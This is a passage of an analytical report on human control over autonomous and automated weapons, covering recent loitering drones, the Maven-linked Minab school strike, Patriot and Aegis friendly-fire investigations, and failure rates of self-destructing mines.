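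Somebody probably sent out drones in Libya with a setting that allowed them to attack without a link to an operator, but nobody has shown publicly what the drones then did. A record from the control station could settle whether an operator approved each attack.

### The Russian V2U

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition, has left more physical evidence because Ukraine has examined its parts. Ukrainian military intelligence reports that it can search for and select targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). It carries an American Jetson Orin computer for running AI. It apparently navigates without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground.

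Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes a drone that may fly up to 60 kilometres behind the front, alone or in a swarm, and search for anything that matches its stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Launch would then count as activation, and the window would last until the drone struck something, crashed or ran out of power.

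United24 Media reports that operators can also fly the V2U manually over the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. Whether a human is in the loop, and how long the drone acts without human input, could therefore depend on phone coverage. If a Ukrainian phone company blocked the SIM card, the Russian pilot might lose control of the drone without the drone stopping.

All of this comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has an interest in sounding the alarm. The parts are still solid evidence that the drone has the computing power to recognise objects. They don't show how often it chooses a target by itself, because the crater and wreckage may look the same whether a pilot flew the drone into a tank or the drone found the tank alone.

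### Guidance and search in Ukraine

Ukraine uses many drones that finish an attack after losing their link, and people often call them autonomous. Most of those with good public descriptions automate guidance, flying to a target that a person has already chosen. With automated search, the weapon itself selects which object to hit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems may operate without direct human control for some functions, but typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

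The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a clear example of guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) describes a test that a reporter watched. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the stick, and the drone steered itself to the car. Its computer can take over for the last 500 metres, so jamming near the target no longer protects it.

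At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers those 500 metres in 18 seconds. It may strike only the locked object, and only once, so the window is tiny compared with a Harpy's. But a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the strike during those 18 seconds. The American crew over Kosovo needed a link to steer their bomb away from the church.

Whether a drone only guides itself to a target chosen by a human or also searches for its own depends mostly on its software. The Fourth Law trains its drone on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the technology can also be used to choose a target autonomously, but the company's head of testing insisted that humans select the target. As with Anduril's Altius, outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's account of which functions are switched on.

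Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones that it had smuggled close to them in lorries. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal. "Find" could mean that each drone looked for an aircraft a planner had assigned to it, which is guidance with some navigation, or that it dived on whichever parked bomber it recognised first, which is search.

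Even if the drones were searching for targets, the planners had limited them in other ways. The drones started close to their targets and had little time in the air, each could strike only once, and a military airfield has few civilian objects that look like a bomber. The planners could know fairly well what kind of object a drone might hit, though not which aircraft. If the same software were sent to look for lorries near a town, its user would have far less control over the result.

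The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) the day after Spiderweb, when neither side was using AI drones at scale. But by October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis drone, according to NPR. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview-based article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, describes growing use of AI-guided drones and warns that jamming may become less effective against them.

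It is less clear how far the two armies have moved from guidance to search. In September the Ukrainian agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets but could not yet fully replace the operator. The same month McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, described the war as hastening full autonomy. In October the headline of Мартищенко's *Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda article on how the Ukrainian army uses AI, quoted the words "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator." President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. The reports are compatible if some units have drones that can find, select and hit targets on their own and most still rely on a pilot to choose the target.

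Someone quoted in the Radio Svoboda article praised the AI for spotting a target a kilometre away, before the pilot could see it, and marking it with a small square. A pilot who approves the square is in the loop, but the approval adds almost nothing if the pilot still can't make out what is inside it. The laboratory volunteers were worst at resisting a machine in this situation.

### The windows compared

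The table compares the weapons as their users, manufacturers or opponents have described them. For Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, it shows the automatic mode, since in the other modes a person approves each engagement.

| Weapon | Activation | What it may strike | How long, how far and how many strikes | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a ship | Crew selects automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft; in newer versions also helicopters and fast boats | Until the crew changes mode or ammunition runs out; close to the ship; many strikes | Yes, from on board, but often too late for the first shot |
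| Phalanx on land (C-RAM), with each target confirmed | Operator confirms a target | That rocket or shell | One engagement lasting seconds; close to the base | Yes, by refusing to confirm |
| Aegis | Crew selects automatic mode | Air and missile threats that meet preset parameters | Until the crew changes mode or missiles run out; a wide area around the ship; many strikes | Yes, if the crew spots the mistake in time |
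| Patriot | Crew selects automatic mode | Ballistic missiles and aircraft that meet preset parameters | Until the crew changes mode or missiles run out; a wide area around the battery; many strikes | Yes, if the crew spots the mistake in time |
| Harpy | Launch | Radars that are transmitting | At least 2.7 hours; 500 km range; one strike | The design needs no operator after launch |
| Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it | Launch with a setting that needs no link | Apparently convoys and troops | Time and area not public; one strike | Not without a link; the manufacturer denies that the drone can strike autonomously |
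| V2U | Launch, or loss of manual control | Objects that match stored images of military equipment | Time not public; up to 60 km behind the front; one strike | Perhaps, where the phone link works |
| Lupynis-10-TFL-1 | Pilot locks on to a target | The locked target | Last 500 m; one strike | Not once the link is lost |
| Spiderweb drones | Loss of signal, by Ukraine's account | Parked military aircraft | Rest of a short flight; one airbase; one strike | Not once the link is lost |

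The defensive systems potentially have the longest windows and make the most strikes, but they have a crew beside them. The drones each strike only once, and their users rely on this limit because the link that would let a person intervene is usually the first thing the enemy attacks. A swarm weakens the limit because 50 V2Us with the same faulty stored image could make 50 wrong strikes, the aggregate risk that Scharre described.

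### Approval in name only: Maven and the Minab school

Even when a weapon has a very short window and a human in the loop, people may contribute little to choosing its targets. The Maven Smart System raised this problem in the 2026 war in Iran. Maven is software from the American company Palantir that helps staff process intelligence and find targets. It fires nothing and supports the people who decide on strikes, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, and most definitions in this field do not cover it.

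The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

At an average of one target every 86 seconds, the time available to consider each target depended on how many officers shared the approvals. Ten officers working around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and 100 would each have had nearly two and a half hours. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The average does show how much work the review process had to handle, and how tempting it would be to trust the software's output when staff were short.

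On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

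The causes are in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline goes too far, since the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon had published nothing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

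The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, given how American forces normally approve strikes, but he was not reporting the result of an inquiry. An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of its intelligence. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

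Even if a human approved the strike, that would not prove there was real human control. An officer might have studied the file carefully and approved the strike because every document in it was out of date, or might have approved a recommendation from Maven with hardly a glance. The record would show the same approval in either case, unless it also showed how long the officer looked and at what. Newer satellite images would have helped in the first case, while in the second the officer needed more time and a reason to doubt the recommendation.

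A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Maven is not a semi-autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines the term, but the comparison is reasonable. A drone pilot who approves an unclear square on a screen and an officer who approves an old file both depend on a machine's description of something they can't see for themselves.

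US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. This could work well if the second system checks newer or independent information, for example by comparing a target file with last week's satellite image. If it uses the same old records as the first, it will confirm the same mistakes, and the officer who makes the final decision will have to overrule two systems instead of one to reject a wrong target.

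## Accident investigations: supervised weapons that struck the wrong target

Findings from several investigations into earlier accidents with supervised weapons have been published, at least in summary, unlike those of the Minab inquiry. Most of these accidents involved air defences that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. In two of the best-documented cases, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

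### The British Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

- Before the crew started the engines, ground staff tested the aircraft's identification transponder, a radio that answers coded questions from friendly forces. It worked.
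- At some later point the transponder failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit gave no warning, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times without finding anything wrong.
- The Tornado began its descent. A Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles picked it up, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.
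- The battery sent a coded question to the aircraft and got no answer.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

The Patriot crew broke no rules. They were allowed to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, and their equipment identified the Tornado as one. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

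The British board of inquiry partly blamed the target profile. The Army had based it on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The board thought the profile should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts point out that with a narrow profile, the computer may miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle.

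The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from the network. It thought a crew with a wider view of the air traffic would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

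Even without that wider view, the crew could have waited. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The British figure is about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may measure different things, since the last includes the missile's flight. The crew could have asked the neighbouring battery's crew what they saw if they had a minute, but probably not if they had ten seconds.

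It is also unclear whether the crew were in the loop or on the loop. The British summary describes a crew that decided to launch, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement, on 2 April. The published accounts give roughly this order of events:

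- Two F/A-18s were heading back to their aircraft carrier after bombing Baghdad. CNA reports that an American E-3 radar aircraft was tracking them as friendly. Patriot was tracking them as unknown, and did not link its tracks to the E-3's.
- A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which made the same mistake.
- Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target.
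- The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
- Within seconds the system fired. The pilot of the leading F/A-18, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director meant his order only as preparation. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher would fire as soon as it was made ready. His order therefore activated the weapon, although he thought he could still decide whether to fire. With the launchers on standby, he could take a second look at the track only before giving the order, and CNA reports that he did not examine it first.

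Central Command's summary describes a more deliberate launch. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary says that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they faced a real missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. CNA's account is closer to Hawley's, since it also describes an automatic launch a few seconds after an order to change mode. In either version, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same type of equipment and could make the same mistake for the same reason.

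The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. CNA and Central Command say that Patriot mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for one. If he is right, nobody had selected that aircraft, and the case resembles an AMRAAM whose seeker picks up the wrong plane. A better target profile might keep Patriot from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but it would not stop an interceptor's seeker from finding a friendly aircraft after launch.

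Several people could have prevented the shootdown earlier. CNA notes that planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, that the E-3 crew and the Patriot operators had not worked towards a shared picture of the sky, and that nobody consulted a higher headquarters before firing. An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, but Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18, and a crew that believes it is shooting at a missile has no reason to abort. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

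### Two wrong firings out of eleven

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The Army considered this fratricide rate of 18 percent unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, so the two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. A system can leave almost every friendly aircraft alone and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fires, because enemy missiles are so rare. If Iraq had launched 90 missiles instead of nine and everything else had stayed the same, about 2 percent of the engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

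A battery's crew needs to know how likely an alarm is to be true. In 2003, that likelihood was especially low for alarms about anti-radiation missiles. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only time an American battery fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, it hit the Tornado.

The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

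### Why the crews trusted Patriot

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led the study that followed.

Hawley traced the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic. The Army first fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became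 very confident in it. Hawley also mentioned anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects it detected, but Hawley found that crews' training never included this information. The Army gave operators less training after 1991 and put inexperienced people in key positions. Training consisted largely of fixed drills, so crews became good at routines but had little practice judging doubtful cases. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

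The Army had therefore encouraged automation bias. The crews did what it had taught them, and Hawley warns against blaming them too much. One of the Army's investigators later told him that his 1992 paper on the dangers of automating air defence had predicted everything that went wrong.

By 2017 he had become more pessimistic. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", and he no longer knew what adequate training would look like. Because people are so poor at monitoring automation, he considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

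Two shootdowns alone cannot support a claim this strong, but it also rests on decades of Patriot tests and on research into automation elsewhere. Hawley still considers automatic modes necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force first took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. This put a human firmly in the loop, someone with a better view of friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anybody to ask permission, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

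The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists several technical improvements. Battalion command posts got satellite radios, which connected them to the headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise firing. New software was supposed to classify objects better and match tracks from different sources. The radios address the isolation of the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the software addresses the failure to connect the E-3's track with Patriot's.

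The Defense Science Board had also asked for changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control over what a battery does. The Army tested new software together with a larger command post, similar to the one on an Aegis cruiser, which would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van. Hawley's team took part in the evaluation. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, and during the test they again shot down friendly aircraft far too often. The request to release the software to units nevertheless mostly ignored the problems with training and human performance.

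Later training included cases like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Perhaps the most important change, according to Hawley, was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and crews still made the old mistakes in tests, particularly in situations they had not practised.

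The senior British officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft's transponder be checked after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of transponder failure. Both measures were inexpensive, and either might have saved the Tornado without any change to Patriot.

### Iran Air 655

The Patriot crews relied on incorrect information from their system. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an airliner after misreading data that their system had displayed correctly.

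On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and sent warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening on the channels they used. Captain Rogers received reports that the aircraft was descending towards his ship. At 10:51 he decided to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

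The aircraft was climbing, and the ship's Aegis system showed this correctly. Bode and Watts trace the mistake partly to track numbers. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed its number to 4131 to match the label used by another ship. The number 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away, which made it easy to look up the wrong aircraft. Rogers did not know about the change, and an officer who could have checked the altitude on the display didn't do so.

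Another American ship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, had the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This is good evidence that the available information was enough to decide correctly, although the Sides was not in the gun battle.

Rogers also had reason to fear waiting to fire. In May 1987 the captain of the American frigate USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for about an hour without firing at it. The jet hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first.

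Some analysts describe the Vincennes accident as a case of too little trust in automation. If so, the obvious lesson from the Patriot cases, to trust the machine less, would not have helped. The crew needed to look at their display again. The Navy spent seven years studying the human side of the accident and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays to remove the most obvious sources of error.

### The Oerlikon gun in South Africa

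An accident at a South African army training ground in October 2007 is a less certain example. During a live-fire exercise, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired along a line of neighbouring guns and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested that the gun's computer might be at fault, but the official explanation was a mechanical failure. If that explanation is right, the accident is weak evidence about how machines choose targets.

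A gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second, too fast for a stop button to prevent the first hits. A physical block that kept the barrels from turning towards people, or an empty space beside the gun, would have prevented those hits whatever caused the accident.

### USS Gettysburg

Aegis was also involved in an accident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to protect the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. Shortly before 2 a.m., the cruiser shot down an American F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile then followed another F/A-18F, whose pilot tried to outrun it, and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

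TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a detailed summary of the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. They had many problems that night:

- The data link that shares aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks. It failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.
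- The system that identifies friendly aircraft was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know this.
- The ship had reduced her radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
- The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, although she was in charge of its air defence.

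The captain decided to fire, so a human was in the loop. Investigators found that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him, but also said that people at several levels could have prevented it.

The second missile is particularly worrying. A human in the loop can act as Scharre's circuit breaker only after learning of the first mistake. Some people called for a ceasefire, but the crew either ignored the calls or did not hear them.

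The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Officials said the identification fault also affected other ships. Identical systems are risky because they can share a flaw, and this flaw misled the people who were supposed to catch the machine's errors.

### Which mistakes a person could have caught

| Case | Time available | What misled the crew | What might have prevented it |
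|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | From under 10 seconds to about a minute, depending on the account | A missile symbol and a silent transponder | Waiting, or a wider view of air traffic |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A few seconds after the order to make launchers ready | Matching false reports of a missile | Examining the track, or a separate approval for each shot |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About four minutes | Spoken reports that the aircraft was descending | Reading the altitude on the display |
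| F/A-18F, 2024 | Not clear from public accounts | Faulty identification and a poor picture of the sky | Knowing about the faults, or checking with the carrier |

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the best candidate for an accident that a person in the loop would have prevented. If Hawley's account is right, a mode that required approval would have kept the ready launchers from firing while the tactical director looked again. Even then, he might have approved the shot, since two batteries had told him that a missile was coming. If Central Command is right that the director ordered the launch, requiring approval would not have prevented it.

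On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people made the decision to fire. An extra approval from someone relying on the same faulty information would probably have added little. The captain of the Sides reached a better conclusion about the airliner that the Vincennes shot down because he assessed its behaviour himself.

Speed was decisive in fewer of these cases than arguments about machine speed usually suggest. After the order to make the launchers ready, the tactical director had almost no time to prevent the launch, and the South African soldiers had none. But the crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, and the British board thought the crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited. A stop button would not have helped either crew, because both believed they were shooting at the right target.

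### The accidents that did not happen

These cases are poor evidence of how well supervision works, because investigators study the strikes that went wrong. They rarely examine cases in which a crew sees a missile symbol, decides that it is an airliner and holds fire.

The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 do not show how often human supervision worked, because the published summaries do not give the number of false alarms. If the computers wrongly classified 100 friendly aircraft as missiles, crews correctly refused to fire 98 percent of the time, but if the computers made only two such mistakes, supervision never worked. There were certainly some other false alarms. A reporter who was with Patriot batteries during the invasion described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real.

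The good decision on the Sides is well known only because the Vincennes fired at the same aircraft. Similarly, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 on 25 March 2003, and the incident became public after the pilot fired at the battery. Nobody knows whether the battery's crew would have stopped the engagement in time.

The record is also skewed towards accidents that armed forces can investigate easily. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witnesses from both countries. An army that kills civilians in enemy territory may have none of this evidence and less reason to investigate. Much of what investigators find stays secret, including the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot.

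Bode and Watts add that official explanations tend to blame "human error", which draws attention away from the system's design and the tasks it leaves to its operators. The Patriot inquiries partly avoided this by also criticising the software, the rules and the training. But none of these inquiries can show how often supervisors prevent a mistaken attack on an aircraft. To find out, armed forces would have to record the alarms that crews reject as carefully as they record the shots that crews fire.

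## Limits built into weapons: what mines, munitions and drones show

A stop button helps only if somebody realises that the weapon is making a mistake, and the crews of the Vincennes and the first Patriot battery did not. Some limits take effect without anybody having to notice a mistake. Mines have the longest record of such limits, because a mine can still be triggered after the people who laid it have left. New use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

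### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII, a treaty of 1907, dealt mainly with sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. It banned:

- mines without an anchor, unless they became harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them
- anchored mines that stayed dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target

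Together, these rules limited time, area and number of strikes. The one-hour limit also restricted area, because a drifting mine moves with the current. In a current of four kilometres an hour, it could travel only four kilometres before it had to be harmless. The hour began when control ended, not when the mine entered the water, so the rule resembles a modern setting for what a weapon does when it loses its control link.

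The treaty was much weaker on mines that stayed at anchor. Countries promised only to "do their utmost" to make these mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching them, they had to warn shipping as soon as military needs allowed. A country without suitable mines had to convert its stock "as soon as possible".

The treaty also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it does not cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the treaty influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

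### The mines protocol: 30 days and 120 days

The rules for land mines include permitted failure rates. They are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which belongs to the CCW, the same convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets deliver from a distance, the protocol requires a design that meets two figures:

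- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second figure relies on self-deactivation as a back-up, usually through a battery that runs down permanently. Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 could remain live after a month. If all 100 did, the back-up would have to disable 99 of them over the next three months.

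Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same figures unless soldiers mark and monitor the mined area and use fences or other means to keep civilians out. The force must clear the area before abandoning it, or hand it over to another force that accepts the responsibility. These duties lapse if enemy action makes them impossible to carry out, even though civilians are likely to need the protection most at that point.

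The rule is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no failure rate or number of days for them. American policy is stricter on this point. The Department of War (2025) issued interim rules on 2 December that require every American mine, of any type, to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a back-up. They also remove any express limit on where in the world commanders may use mines.

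### What the timers did in the field

GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explained in a 2002 report how the timer on an American scatterable mine works. The mine needs two signals at launch, one physical (such as spin) and one electronic, and the electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, it tests its circuits. About one mine in 200 fails this test and blows up at once. The others stay live until a target sets them off or they self-destruct at between 80 and 100 percent of the set time, so mines with a four-hour setting start to self-destruct after three hours and 12 minutes.

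The Pentagon's mine office told GAO that only one mine in 10,000 fails to destroy itself, and that tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground had left no live ones. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance that a mine is still active after its set time at six in a million (ABC News, 2020). But according to the Army's 1998 field manual, between 2 and 5 percent of these mines fail to self-destruct.

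The 1991 Gulf War tested self-destructing mines in real conditions. American forces reported using about 118,000, of which about 12 should have failed at the official rate. A contractor that cleared one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 that had failed. That is 1.7 percent of all the mines used, not counting any in the other six sectors or in Iraq.

The Pentagon questioned the contractor's data, with some reason. The count includes 746 anti-tank mines of a type called RAAM, although the Pentagon says its forces fired only 432. But even if the contractor misidentified all 746, the other 1,231 mines would be about 1 percent of the total, or 100 times the official rate. In its *Reply by DOD to GAO Report* (2004), the Pentagon also complained that the auditors' draft confused mines with other unexploded munitions. This objection does not affect the figure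 of 1,977, because the contractor listed mines separately. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance work and thought the recording thorough and accurate.

Later military tests also found failures, though these included harmless mines as well as dangerous ones. In one test of the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from a vehicle or helicopter, 66 of 564 mines failed. Only one was a dud that could still explode, while 24 had never armed.

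The table applies the different rates to a full Volcano load. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (13 hectares) and that the Army is testing a version that does so autonomously.

| Figure | Failure rate | Failures among 960 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon mine office | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Kuwait, from one sector's count | At least 1.7% | At least 16 |
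| Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 19–48 |
| Army study of RAAM mines, 2000, short timer | Over 7% | Over 67 |
| Army study of RAAM mines, 2000, long timer | Over 10% | Over 96 |
| Limit in the protocol after 30 days | 10% | 96 |

The rows are not fully comparable because the Army study counted duds, which may include mines that never armed. Still, the true failure rate is very probably far above one in 10,000. With even a 5 percent failure rate, nobody can safely walk across the field when the time is up, though this is a great improvement on mines with no timer, all of which could stay live for years. Disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching mines with a 15-day timer, and then normally blow them up from a distance.

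A mine that deactivates itself when its battery dies still contains explosive, so it can remain dangerous. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen duds explode in Kuwait more than a year after the war, with no apparent trigger, and suspected that the desert heat was the cause.

Unreliable limits also make a weapon less useful to its owner. Some American commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to use mines anywhere their own troops might have to cross. The mines still in American stocks date from 1997 or earlier. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls their failure rates unpredictable and often unknown.

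Mines with these old timers may have been used in war again in 2026. In March, images from a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft drop as part of a system called Gator. Iranian state television said several people had died. CBS News, in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, reports that US Central Command declined to comment and that the network could not verify the images.

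The timer on a Gator mine can run for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and does not always work, according to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that such a mine could explode by itself next to somebody who did not know it was there, so a timer that works can also kill people. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked whether American forces had used the mines, whether they had warned civilians, and what precautions they took against munitions that fail.

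### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

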